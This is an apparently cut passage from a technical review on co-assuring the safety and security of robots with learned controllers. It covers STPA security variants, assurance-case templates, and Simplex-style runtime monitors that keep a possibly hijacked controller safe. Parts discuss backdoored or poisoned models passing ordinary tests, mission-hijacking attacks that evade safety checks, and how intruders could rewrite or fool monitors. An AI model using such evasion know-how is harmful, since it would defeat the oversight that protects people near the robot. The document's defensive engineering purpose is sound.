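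An analyst may miss the theft of a robot's logs even though the handbook lists the loss of sensitive information as an example of a loss. Two steps after identifying losses, the analyst goes through the controllers' commands one at a time, and someone can copy the logs without any controller giving a wrong command.

Yu and colleagues propose a variant called STPA-DFSec, in which analysts diagram how data flow between functions, such as encrypting or transmitting a message. For each function, they consider what happens if it does not run, runs under improper conditions or takes too long. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other functions call it, the computing resources and the communication links. They use confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts from the first step.

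They analysed the digital key with both methods. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every STPA-Sec scenario, as well as additional ones. In their example of an additional scenario, an attacker uses up the computing resources so that a function finishes too late. They say that STPA-Sec cannot identify this scenario. That claim seems too strong, because the handbook's brake example already includes a command that comes too late because of processing delays, and an analyst who considered how an adversary might cause such delays would probably find the same scenario. They also designed one of the methods and carried out both analyses themselves, which they acknowledge might have influenced the results. They plan experiments with different groups of analysts.

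A second study, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020), applies the data-flow method to the systems that diagnose cars and update their software. It treats a leak of sensitive information as a hazard in its own right, and it identifies 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker bypasses the check on incoming data and the system reports that the data are fine. The resulting constraints are that nothing may bypass the check and that the system must detect any bypass and abort. A robot that receives new model weights over a network would need similar constraints.

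These prompts help analysts find places an attacker could target, but they provide little information about the attacker's aims and abilities. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* addresses that gap by combining a modified STPA with a model of the adversary. It also uses Event-B, the modelling language used to expose the contradiction between the fire door and the burglar-proof door.

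### Controllers that learn from data

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed how researchers had applied STPA to systems with learned components. The search found 144 papers, of which 31 combined the two subjects. Road vehicles were the most common application. Only five papers considered security, and none of the six on collaborative or mobile robots did.

The survey identifies two gaps. The first is that almost all the papers analysed the system only in operation, although a model's mistakes may come from its training data or design. Only two papers included the development process, and both were among the five that considered security. The second gap is that every paper treated the learned model as a single block.

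Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps. Analysts add control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, with the developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. They also consider what could go wrong in each layer of the model.

The example is an emergency brake for cars, controlled by a model that learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Ordinary STPA can show that the brake might not receive the correct signal. The analysts used DeepSTPA to trace this to developers designing an incomplete reward, for instance by neglecting one of the system's secondary goals. They also found that a badly chosen layer setting in the model could discard too much of the input.

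The resulting safety requirements are mostly standard training techniques, such as making the training data more varied. These are sensible, but a requirement to vary the data doesn't set a required level of braking performance, so it would be difficult to use as a claim in an assurance case. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and STPA as "partial" in finding hazards and causes, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on a count of hazards.

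For a controller that may be compromised, the development loops are probably the more useful half. A backdoor enters through the training data or the training process, and a diagram of the finished robot includes neither. Once the diagram includes the people who supply and prepare the data, analysts can treat a poisoned demonstration like any other false input. But the emergency-brake study covers only developers' mistakes, so it does not test this use of the method. Layer-by-layer analysis would be much harder for a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, because engineers usually cannot say what a given layer is for.

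### How much an analysis finds

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees, failure tables and HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more, at a much lower cost. When analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, in some cases only STPA found the cause. This unbroken record calls for some caution because the people reporting it teach the method. Their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to workshop presentations for some of them.

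Yu and colleagues summarise a comparison by Wei and Madnick that had a more mixed result. Wei and Madnick analysed wireless updates to car software using STPA-Sec and CHASSIS. In CHASSIS, analysts describe how people could misuse a system and draw the messages between its parts. STPA-Sec identified more hazards and was better at including people and organisations, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle and considering what an attacker might do.

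Counting scenarios is a poor way to compare methods. In the digital-key study, one data-flow scenario could correspond to several STPA-Sec scenarios because many commands use the same function. The STPA-Sec list could therefore be longer without covering more ways to cause harm.

No count can show what an analysis has missed. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, and it is hard to think of a fifth. This means that every dangerous command will fit one of the types, but analysts may still fail to think of some of those commands. For an arm that receives new joint positions many times a second, most dangerous movements are of the second type, a command given when it is dangerous. Analysts have to think of the situations that make a command dangerous, and there is no complete list of them. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a security analysis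 complete and that the results normally depend on what the analyst knows.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, tries to reduce this dependence by giving loss scenarios a formal structure, like the one unsafe control actions already have. The structure should help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers look for gaps, such as a branch with no scenarios. This is useful in an assurance case, but a branch with one scenario may still lack an important one.

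### Conflicts with the people who operate the system

A security measure can make a safe command harder to give, as in the dispute over the ship's password. *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, by Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, describes other conflicts. Remote access for maintenance can give attackers another way in. Automation reduces routine work but can leave operators less aware of what is happening when an attack requires them to intervene.

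The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded a software tool to reveal such conflicts early, and published the lessons in November 2025. Dstl's *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025) explains that the tool had to support STPA. Its developers extended CAIRIS, an open-source program, so that analysts could link unsafe control actions to the steps of a person's task, the conditions that affect performance, and the system's security weaknesses.

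Dstl tested it on Pandora, a planned drone that would carry ammunition, batteries and medicine to military units. The supplier had to write the requirements for a phone plugin that tracks the deliveries. In about a week, it produced 26 general requirements, 23 for safety and human factors, and 8 for security. Dstl then checked these against the points it had expected them to cover. The requirements covered 69% of the points on equipment and half of those on training, but none on military doctrine. Dstl believes that better access to defence experts, better time management and more quality control would have raised these figures significantly.

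Thron and colleagues, some of whom were on the team that built the tool, report that it revealed security controls that would have added to operators' workload during urgent tasks. They say some of these would have gone unnoticed without the safety and human-factors analysis. They also conclude that the process made late redesign less likely, but they did not follow any project far enough to measure that, and nobody wrote the same requirements without the tool for comparison.

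Dstl's five recommendations deal mostly with ordinary project work. One concerns requirements that fall outside a project's scope. For example, the supplier had written that the drone must detect false GPS signals, which is reasonable, but a phone plugin cannot do it. Dstl advises passing such requirements, with the analysis behind them, to whoever is responsible. The buyer of a robot arm would face the same problem on finding that the arm's safety depended on how another company had trained the model.

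Dstl also recommends discussing the problem with users and experts before fixing the solution, because the supplier had specified a particular encryption method when users only needed a secure channel. It also recommends linking requirements consistently to the analysis that supports them. In the trial, an engineer who could not use the tool had sent in requirements separately, and some of the failures named in the final document did not match those in the model.

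The remaining two recommendations are to build routine quality checks into the tools and to state which skills the work requires. The supplier had expertise in safety, security and human factors but still ran into confusion about what human factors and security specialists would understand by "risk".

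## How an assurance case changes when attackers are considered

A hazard analysis lists the ways a machine could hurt someone. In the assurance case, engineers have to persuade a reader that they have dealt with each one. Once the list includes attacks, some arguments that used to be convincing no longer work, even though the machine is the same. For example, the claim that operators will notice a fault is much weaker if an attacker can falsify their display.

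In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined each claim in a small safety case to see what an attacker would change. In their view, the hazards stay the same. An infusion pump that delivers too much of a drug is dangerous whether a programming error or an intruder causes the overdose. But the hazard may be more likely to lead to an accident, because the designers can no longer assume that everyone around the device means well.

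### A safety case for a small device

The example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. Its top claim is that the device, once in use, delivers its service "OK", meaning that it does its job, people can operate it, and it is safe. The supporting claims run as follows:

1. The device is OK at first, and it will stay OK.
2. It will stay OK because it detects and responds to later events, such as component failures, or hands the problem to another system.
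3. It is OK at first because someone has configured it correctly, its users have had training, and the device was OK when they bought it.
4. The purchased device was OK because evaluators found an example of it to be OK, and the supply chain delivers equivalent devices.
5. The evaluated example was OK because it has the required safety properties, its developers have addressed its vulnerabilities and hazards, and its design is suitable.

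The table shows what happens to these claims when Bloomfield and colleagues add an attacker.

| Claim | Change once there is an attacker |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | Describe the expected attackers; add claims that the device protects confidential information and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will stay OK | Cover malicious events as well as accidental ones; expect attackers to improve |
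| Its configuration is correct | Same wording, but more evidence on who can change settings and who checks them |
| Its users have had training | Same wording, but training includes security |
| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device | Same wording, but the claim matters much more |
| It has the required safety properties | Add security properties, and show that they do not get in the way of safety |
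| Developers have addressed vulnerabilities and hazards | Look beyond the product to its whole life cycle and every organisation involved |
| The design is suitable | Reduce risks in supply, configuration, use and storage; add security controls |

Even when a claim keeps its wording, it needs much more evidence once attackers are considered. For example, a checklist and a competent technician might once have been enough to show that the configuration was correct. Bloomfield and colleagues now match this claim with security controls from a US government catalogue, such as giving each user as few permissions as possible and dividing sensitive duties between people.

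The claim about the future becomes much harder to support. A designer's list of components that might fail will still be roughly right in ten years, but by then attackers will have better tools and the installed protections will be the same. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could greatly affect how long equipment can stay in service. They also distinguish resilience to events that designers planned for from resilience to events that designers dismissed or never thought of, which they consider much harder to achieve. They suggest adding an explicit claim about resilience, so that the case also covers how the device adapts and recovers.

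New security properties can conflict with old safety properties. In a later article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) point out that many systems in railways and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy for an attacker to put them out of service. Stopping therefore supports the claim that a system is safe but weakens the claim that it does its job.

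British safety cases usually have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be "problematical" for security risks. The test requires weighing a risk against the cost of reducing it further, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely an attack is.

An attacker can also interfere with the evidence. Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in development tools, mainly because a tool might contain mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues add that an attacker might make a tool insert malicious code or leave findings out of its reports. Confidence in a clean test report therefore depends on how well the software that produced it was protected.

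Analysts who use evidence from simulation replace a claim about a real system with a claim about a model of it. Netkachova and Bloomfield want them to justify that the model, its use and its surroundings are realistic enough. This justification can also help to rebut exaggerated claims about attacks. In 2013, Hugo Teso told a security conference that it was possible to hijack an aircraft with an Android phone, and demonstrated this on a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper assurance case would have exposed the difference between the simulator and certified flight systems. The many attacks on simulated robot arms need the same check before anyone uses them as evidence for or against a safety claim.

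Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of such a case has to address security explicitly. They base this on one outline rather than a finished case for a real product, so their evidence shows where security enters an argument but not how much work it adds.

### The tested device and the delivered one

For a learned controller, the claim about the supply chain is probably the most important one in the example. Evaluators test one device, and the case assumes that the buyer receives something equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues found this equivalence hard to show for digital systems even after supposedly small changes. A robot's model may change a lot after evaluation, for instance when the buyer fine-tunes it on demonstrations from its own factory, and the buyer is then, strictly speaking, running a model that nobody has evaluated.

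Testing the delivered robot on ordinary tasks does not establish equivalence either, because a backdoored model can do about as well on them as a clean one.

Comparing the installed weights with a protected copy of the evaluated weights would reveal a substituted model, but a match only shows that the two models are the same. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the evaluation, both the evaluated robot and the delivered robot contain it. The equivalence claim is then true but doesn't rule out the backdoor. The case depends instead on the claim that the developers have addressed vulnerabilities, and that claim must also cover the people who supplied the data.

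*Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from BSI, the UK's national standards body, lists common false assumptions. One is that a product arrives with its integrity intact. Another is that engineers can treat a bought component as a black box and rely on the supplier's claims and published interface descriptions. BSI warns that components may have undocumented capabilities that an adversary could discover. This warning applies especially to pretrained models, because even their suppliers cannot fully describe what they will do.

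*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that checking a robot's actions once, before use, is not enough, because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. The paper also argues that safety is not compositional, meaning that a robot built from safe layers is not necessarily safe. An assurance case that splits a large claim into smaller ones therefore also needs a claim about how the parts interact.

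### The coffee cup

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada arrived at a similar method after first treating safety and security as equals. They took that earlier approach in an assurance case for over-the-air car software updates, published in 2018, and it helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates. They later began to doubt the approach because malicious acts can bypass the safety measures built into a system. This suggested to them that they could start from the safety measures and look for ways around them.

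*Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, 2023) proposes building the safety case first, then searching it for claims, assumptions and evidence that malicious acts would invalidate. They chose a disposable coffee cup as their example because it has no software, which makes clear that they mean malicious acts of every kind, not only hacking.

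The top claim is that the coffee cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. Four claims support it: the requirements are right, the design meets them, production preserves the cup's safety, and storage keeps it safe until use. To focus on burns from coffee at 80 to 100 degrees Celsius, the case also assumes that the cup contains no toxic material. That assumption is reasonable if the only concern is a bad batch of cardboard, but not if someone might try to poison customers. A robot's safety case might similarly assume that the model will behave in the factory as it did in trials.

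Bandur and colleagues then follow the argument down to the storage of cups before they reach a shop. The original safety case has three claims at this point:

- Storage protects the cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances.
- Each package carries storage instructions.
- Somebody checks the storage every week and records the result.

All three rely on people doing the right thing. The obvious remedy is to add three security claims: the company restricts and monitors access to the store, protects packages from tampering, and vets the people with access.

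Bandur and colleagues advise against merely adding a separate security branch beside every safety claim. The branches overlap, which makes the assurance case harder to maintain, and people are less likely to notice when a safety measure and a security measure affect each other.

To merge the branches, they looked closely at the wording. The safety claims were about cups, while the security claims were about packages of cups, because a package is what an intruder would open. Nothing prevented them from writing the safety claims about packages too. The six claims then became four:

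- Packages are in a restricted, monitored area where moisture, pressure and toxic substances cannot harm the cups, by accident or through malice.
- The company vets everyone with access and repeats this periodically.
- Nobody can remove or change the instructions without leaving a visible trace.
- At least two people check the packages every week for damage and tampering, and their names go into a record that nobody can alter.

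The numbers are placeholders, but the last claim shows why merging helps. One inspection now provides evidence about both damp and sabotage. The second inspector and the permanent record would be excessive for damp alone, but they make sense if one of the inspectors could be the saboteur.

Bandur and colleagues do not fully accept that measures against accidents will also be sufficient against malice. A well-designed lid keeps the coffee in when somebody knocks the cup over, but a malicious person can damage the lid beforehand in a way that the customer doesn't see. Safeguards normally work when an accident happens, but an attacker can remove the safeguard first, as with the range finder in the welding cell.

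The proposal also includes two reusable argument patterns. The first supports a claim about a product with claims about the process and the people behind it. A claim about hazards, for instance, also needs evidence that the analysis method was suitable and the analysts were competent. The second supports claims that a list, such as a list of hazards, is complete. Besides the original analysis, the case includes evidence that independent experts looked for further hazards and found none. This is sensible, but the evidence is weaker against attackers, who may search for longer than the experts did and have no reason to report what they find.

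Bandur and colleagues say that this is not a full security analysis. The search works only on what the safety case contains, so it depends on somebody having written the assumptions down. It also does not apply to parts of the argument that only describe a safety process, such as a hazard analysis that considered only accidents. If that analysis missed a dangerous state, the search will not necessarily find it.

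### Attacks that break no safety rule

An attacker can also take control of a robot's mission without making the robot break any of its safety rules. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) tested this on robots that take commands from a language model. The researchers wrote eleven attacks that hijacked the robot's mission using only physically safe actions, and a safety check correctly accepted all eleven. When they added a second check, on whether the robot had authorisation for each action, the system blocked every attack and still completed all the legitimate tasks. The researchers had designed the attacks to pass the safety check, so the results don't measure how common such attacks would be.

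Whether an attack belongs in a safety case depends on which harms the case covers. Suppose an attacker sends a hospital robot to the wrong ward with a patient's medicine. The robot may drive safely, so a case about collisions would be unaffected, but the patient could still be harmed. PAS 11281, a British code of practice for vehicles, recognises this problem. According to guidance from the University of York, the code states that security concerns can change the system's boundary, which other systems could affect safety, who has a stake in the system, and whether the designers' safety assumptions are still valid. York expects industry to find the code challenging.

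### Separate teams with agreed points of contact

The device and coffee cup examples each end with a single assurance case. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) argue for keeping separate safety and security cases. They agree that if the safety and security teams ignore each other, conflicts come to light late, when changes are expensive. But they consider a fully unified process unrealistic, and note that industry has not widely adopted any of the existing unified methods.

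Johnson and Kelly's alternative is independent co-assurance, in which the safety and security teams keep their own methods and experts but exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. To give the two cases a common structure, they took an existing set of principles for safety-related software and rewrote it for security, replacing hazards with vulnerabilities. The result is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF).

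Johnson's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), develops the framework in detail. Its motivating example is the Aurora test of 2007, in which researchers showed that a cyberattack could destroy a power generator. The attack worked through the protective relays that were meant to keep the generator from connecting to the grid out of step. The danger came from the combination of relays, which power engineers knew about, and intrusions, which security specialists knew about. Six years later, only two suppliers offered a device to protect against the attack.

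SSAF has a technical model for linking risks and a socio-technical model for everything that affects how people do this work. The technical model has five steps:

1. The teams agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points. They may keep different definitions of a word such as "likelihood", provided that they understand how the definitions relate.
2. Each team sets out its own process and records any missing information.
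3. Each team builds its own argument and connects it to the evidence.
4. Together, the teams link attacks on the security side to failures on the safety side.
5. When something changes, they update the links and follow them to the affected claims.

Johnson illustrates this with an insulin pump. The safety engineers have a fault tree showing what could make the pump deliver more insulin than the user intended, and one of the causes is a malicious command. The security engineers have an attack tree showing how somebody could issue that command, with the countermeasures. A link joins the two trees at the malicious command.

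In October 2016, researchers disclosed three flaws in a real insulin pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. It communicated without encryption, its pairing with the remote was weak, and it could not tell an old message from a new one. If engineers add these flaws to the attack tree, they can see that the countermeasures are no longer sufficient and follow the link to the safety claim that the design adequately controls the risk of excess insulin. This identifies the claim they need to re-examine, but they still have to decide what to do about the pump.

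Johnson applied the method to flaws that were already public, so the example shows how the links work but not that a team would have made the right ones beforehand. Nothing warns the teams when a link is missing, so if neither team had linked the chatbot in Unitree's G1 humanoid to its walking, a newly discovered flaw in the chatbot would not have led anyone to review the claims about the robot's movement.

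### Who is responsible for what

The socio-technical model covers shared concepts, organisational structure, people, processes and tools. For each, Johnson provides questions that should expose gaps, such as whether each team's tools are good enough for the two teams to work together.

Johnson used the questions to compare two sets of principles from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, one for safety cases and one for security plans. Neither set explained what an operator should do if the safety case and the security plan conflicted, for instance if safety required the plant to stop and security required it to continue. Only the safety principles included an instruction for designers to treat safety and security as complementary.

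A workshop with 12 of the regulator's inspectors also revealed a difference in responsibility. Safety cases had clear owners, but the person who had to carry out a security plan was often not the person who wrote it. A fault tree would not show this separation, which could determine how well a site responds to an attack.

### How far the framework has been tried

Johnson describes the evaluation of SSAF as partial. It did not include a full industrial project, so Johnson tested pieces of the framework separately:

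| Part of SSAF | What Johnson tried it on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-technical questions | The nuclear principles and workshop; 611 public comments on a draft code of practice | Johnson classified all the material |
| Synchronisation points | A European railway signalling project (six points) and investigations after an incident (seven points) | Johnson chose the points; no teams worked with them |
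| Links between safety and security | Requirements from two standards; an autonomous infusion pump; security deception tools | Other researchers made the links in the last two studies, but Johnson had trained them |

The inspectors were mostly positive but warned that the framework could add work on small projects and that its success depended on people's communication skills. The railway project's head of safety found the analysis informative but said that security staff needed to take part.

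Johnson also compared SSAF with seven other approaches, including ones based on STPA and fault trees. Only SSAF got full marks in all five categories, but Johnson had designed it to have the capabilities being scored and awarded the marks from published descriptions. Johnson acknowledges the possible bias and claims only that SSAF produces a more robust argument, meaning one that holds up better as risks change. This limited claim is appropriate because nobody measured whether teams using SSAF missed fewer interactions than other teams.

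The framework has nevertheless become the basis of professional guidance. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (March 2025) uses SSAF to structure a co-assurance case, a joint argument about safety and security. SCSC says that existing codes and standards require the two fields to interact but offer little guidance on building such an argument. The document extends a code of practice containing 15 safety and security principles from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* lists several of these principles, including that a company's board is accountable for both safety and security and that the company defines how it governs their interaction.

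SCSC planned guidance in three areas. According to its 2025 web page, *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, it had published the part on coordinating the work and was still writing the part on evaluating risk, which would include trade-offs between safety and security. The part on matching the two fields' terms was on hold. SSAF's first step is to agree on terms, so without a common reference, each project has to define its own.

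### One case or two

Engineers therefore have three main options. They can write one case that gives safety and security equal weight, start from a safety case and examine how an attacker could undermine it, or keep two cases and link them. The table compares what each would mean in practice.

| | One case for both | Safety case searched for malice | Two linked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Little, because both sides share claims and evidence | Little, if engineers merge claims instead of adding security branches | Most, because engineers maintain two arguments and the links |
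| Expertise | People who know both fields, or a lot of joint work | Safety engineers with help from people who understand attackers | Specialists in each field who can explain their results to each other |
| Interactions that people may miss | Fewest in principle, if the right people take part | Attacks that affect no claim in the safety case | Anything that neither team thinks of linking |
| Upkeep | A new attack may reopen a large, shared argument | Engineers recheck the claims that the attack affects | The security team updates its own case and follows the links |

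The best argument for a single case is that it helps developers find conflicts between safety and security while they are still cheap to resolve. Netkachova and Bloomfield write that companies do not want to "pay twice for assurance", or to discover a conflict that forces them to redesign the system. Some of the work also overlaps. For example, analysing program code for errors is useful to both fields, and judging whether somebody could exploit an error, and what would happen, requires expertise in both. McMaster's case for car updates also supports the approach, since it helped to find a real vulnerability, although its creators later preferred to start from safety.

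Many companies already have a safety case, so starting from safety lets them begin with the claims that protect people, without analysing every threat to the company's data. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their risk assessment as an addition to existing safety cases. Another article, *Security Informed Safety*, describes two codes of practice, for rail and road vehicles, that build on this work and are mainly for people with a safety background. The weakness of starting from safety is that engineers will not find an attack that breaks no safety rule, as *AuthGuard-R* demonstrates.

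Expertise is the strongest reason for keeping separate safety and security cases. Johnson and Kelly observe that security teams are often small, so their members cannot attend every meeting that a joint method requires. They also worry that people trained in one field will overestimate how well they understand the other. Security cases are a newer practice than safety cases, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes, and training in how the two fit together is still developing. CyBOK's *Request for proposals on Security Informed Safety* invited people to create teaching materials for a guide that was still in preparation.

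Separate safety and security cases also make it easier to keep sensitive details secret. A safety case has to be open enough for a certifier to check, and Johnson and Kelly point out that this can give attackers a blueprint of the system's weaknesses. A separate security case can be shown to fewer people. The teams still have to share some of its contents, or the safety engineers will rely on protections they cannot judge. BSI includes this problem in its list of false assumptions, noting that safety engineers assume security is perfect and security engineers assume the same about safety.

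Separate safety and security cases are also easier to maintain, because major security updates can arrive faster than engineers can repeat a joint analysis. But this advantage holds only if somebody keeps the links between the cases up to date. Two cases that were consistent at certification can later become inconsistent even if neither team makes a mistake.

Nobody has tried all three options on the same system, so the choice rests on argument and a few examples. Bandur and colleagues planned to compare their method with one that treats safety and security as equals, but their paper contains no results. Dstl ran its drone trial because no tools or worked examples existed for integrating safety and human factors with secure design.

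For a robot with a learned controller, it seems sensible to write joint claims wherever the same evidence has to satisfy both safety and security engineers. For example, safety engineers need a record of which weights are installed to know that their test results apply to this robot, and security engineers need it to detect tampering. If each team keeps its own record, the two can disagree. There is less reason to merge claims about the company's staff database, which doesn't affect how the robot moves.

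### What the templates leave to be assumed

The device, the coffee cup and the insulin pump are useful patterns for a robot's assurance case, but none includes an attack on a learned model. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its example, a case about the adversarial robustness of large language models, meaning how well the models withstand deliberately manipulated inputs. The paper turns the GSN standard into a form that software can search, so that engineers can find and update the parts of a case that a change affects.

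| Template | Attack on a learned model | What engineers would have to add for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Device example | Not in the example, though it covers malicious events and the supply chain | Claims about training data, weights and manipulated inputs |
| McMaster method | Not in the example, though the search would cover it | An explicit assumption about the model, so that reviewers can challenge it |
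| SSAF | Not in the insulin pump example, though its links can represent it | Links from attacks on the model to dangerous movements |
| OntoGSN | Explicit in the example | An argument from the model's output to movement and physical harm |

There are also templates specifically for machine learning, such as AMLAS. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes it as a process with safety case patterns for collecting evidence that a learned component is safe to integrate into an autonomous system. If engineers use such evidence without adding claims about tampering, they are assuming that nobody has poisoned the data, replaced the model or manipulated its inputs. They should at least write that assumption into the case, because they can use the McMaster search to challenge only what the case contains.

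Even a template that covers attacks on the model does not specify what should happen when one succeeds. Gao and colleagues hold that a safety claim needs a clear definition of intervention authority, meaning who or what can change, reject or replace a robot's action. A compromised controller cannot be trusted with that authority over its own actions. The device example's claim about the future allows for this by having a device pass any event it cannot handle to another system. For a robot, the claim then depends on whether the other system can recognise the danger in time and whether the attacker has compromised it too.

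## Safety arguments that do not rely on the learned controller

The system that takes over from a learned controller only has to keep the robot out of dangerous states, and need not do the robot's job well. A program that can brake an arm is much simpler than one that can assemble a gearbox, so engineers can often verify it thoroughly. They can then base the safety claim on that program and argue that the robot stays safe whatever the learned controller commands. As in the welding cell, this argument holds only if an attacker can influence nothing beyond the learned controller.

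The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that it is becoming more important as controllers use more machine learning. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

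### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex controller does the robot's work but is not fully verified. Engineers have verified that the backup controller keeps the machine safe, though it may be able to do little else. A runtime monitor, which Simplex papers call the decision module, watches the machine and switches to the backup controller when necessary.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The monitor must switch before the machine reaches a dangerous state, because a moving machine takes time to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two sets of states. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. A state is recoverable if the backup controller could take over at that moment and keep the machine in admissible states from then on.

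Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Every state in which it has not touched the wall is admissible. But its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 1 metre, so its state is recoverable only if it is at least 1 metre from the wall. At half a metre, its state is still admissible but not recoverable, because braking can no longer prevent the collision.

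The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks the robot only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate towards the wall until the next check. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot would cover 21 centimetres in that time and reach 2.2 metres per second. It would then need 1.21 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at 1.42 metres. The calculation does not assume that the controller behaves sensibly, so the result also holds for a hijacked one.

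For machines with several moving parts, engineers can sometimes use a matrix to calculate a recoverable set. Let x be the list of the machine's positions and speeds, measured from a safe resting point. The engineers look for a backup controller and a matrix P such that xᵀPx, which behaves somewhat like energy, always falls while the backup controller is running. If xᵀPx starts below 1, it then stays below 1 for as long as that controller runs. If every state with xᵀPx < 1 is admissible, these states form a recoverable set.

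Engineers can directly construct a trusted backup controller and monitor when the machine's equations of motion and safety limits are linear, or when a linear approximation is good enough. Otherwise there is no direct way to do so, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Engineers can also calculate switching rules in advance that are quick to check. However, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), these rules become too conservative when the proof behind them covers too few states. The backup controller then interrupts safe work.

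### Checking the plan instead of the backup controller

Mehmood and colleagues avoid the need for a verified backup controller. In their black-box version, the monitor checks each backup plan while the machine is running:

1. The complex controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends with one that the machine can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
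3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the machine's motion is uncertain, it calculates every state that the machine could reach.
4. If all the states are admissible, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, it carries out the next command of the last sequence it approved.

The machine starts with an approved plan, and the monitor replaces each plan only with another approved plan. By induction, the machine stays safe regardless of what either controller outputs. This argument suits a compromised learned controller because the proof requires no assumptions about that controller's intentions or competence.

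A monitor that rejected every proposal would be just as safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the complex controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that sequence.

In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle at the same time. Without the monitor, two aircraft collided, but with it, all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

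The proof requires an accurate model of the machine and a correct monitor. Mehmood and colleagues were mainly concerned with controllers that make mistakes. They suggest running such controllers on separate hardware as an extra precaution, for example so that a crash does not take down a shared operating system. Separate hardware is more than an extra precaution when an attacker may have taken over the controller, because an intruder on a shared computer could rewrite the monitor.

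### Versions built for a compromised controller

Early Simplex systems ran both controllers and the monitor as programs on one computer. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted a later version in which the backup controller and the monitor run on their own chip. They were responding to Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings.

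In S3A, the Secure System Simplex Architecture, a separate chip reads the sensors and passes the readings to the main computer. The chip also controls whether the main computer's commands reach the motor, so an intruder with full administrator rights on the main computer still cannot command the motor directly.

The chip also measures how long the control program takes to run. On the test system, a motorised cart that balances an upright rod, each run took between 4.8 and 5.4 millionths of a second. Mohan and colleagues simulated an intrusion by adding extra calculations to the program, and the chip detected the delay within 5.7 millionths of a second. When they had an attacker try to topple the rod and limited the monitor to tracking the cart and rod, it took five control cycles, or a tenth of a second, to react.

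The timing check would probably be much less useful for a learned controller. It works because traditional control programs are simple and take almost the same time on every run. A backdoor or an adversarial patch changes the numbers a model calculates, but not necessarily how long the calculation takes. Monitoring the machine's physical state does not have this weakness, and Mohan and colleagues rely on it when an intruder imitates the normal timing.

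*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses a single computer and a small separate timer. The method works because restarting a computer from protected storage removes an intruder for a while, and physical machines take time to reach a dangerous state. After each restart, the computer keeps its network and other external connections switched off while a backup controller stabilises the machine and the computer calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to cause harm. It sets the timer for a shorter period, then reconnects and starts the main controller. Once set, the timer accepts no further instructions until it has forced the next restart.

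For a restart after time δ to be safe, the calculation has to establish three things:

- No possible series of commands can make the machine leave the admissible states before the restart is complete.
- The backup controller can then keep the machine admissible while it recovers.
- The machine ends up in a recoverable state.

If no value of δ satisfies all three, the backup controller stays in control until the machine is further from danger. Abdi and colleagues tested this method on a laboratory helicopter mounted on a stand and on a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

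| | Laboratory helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
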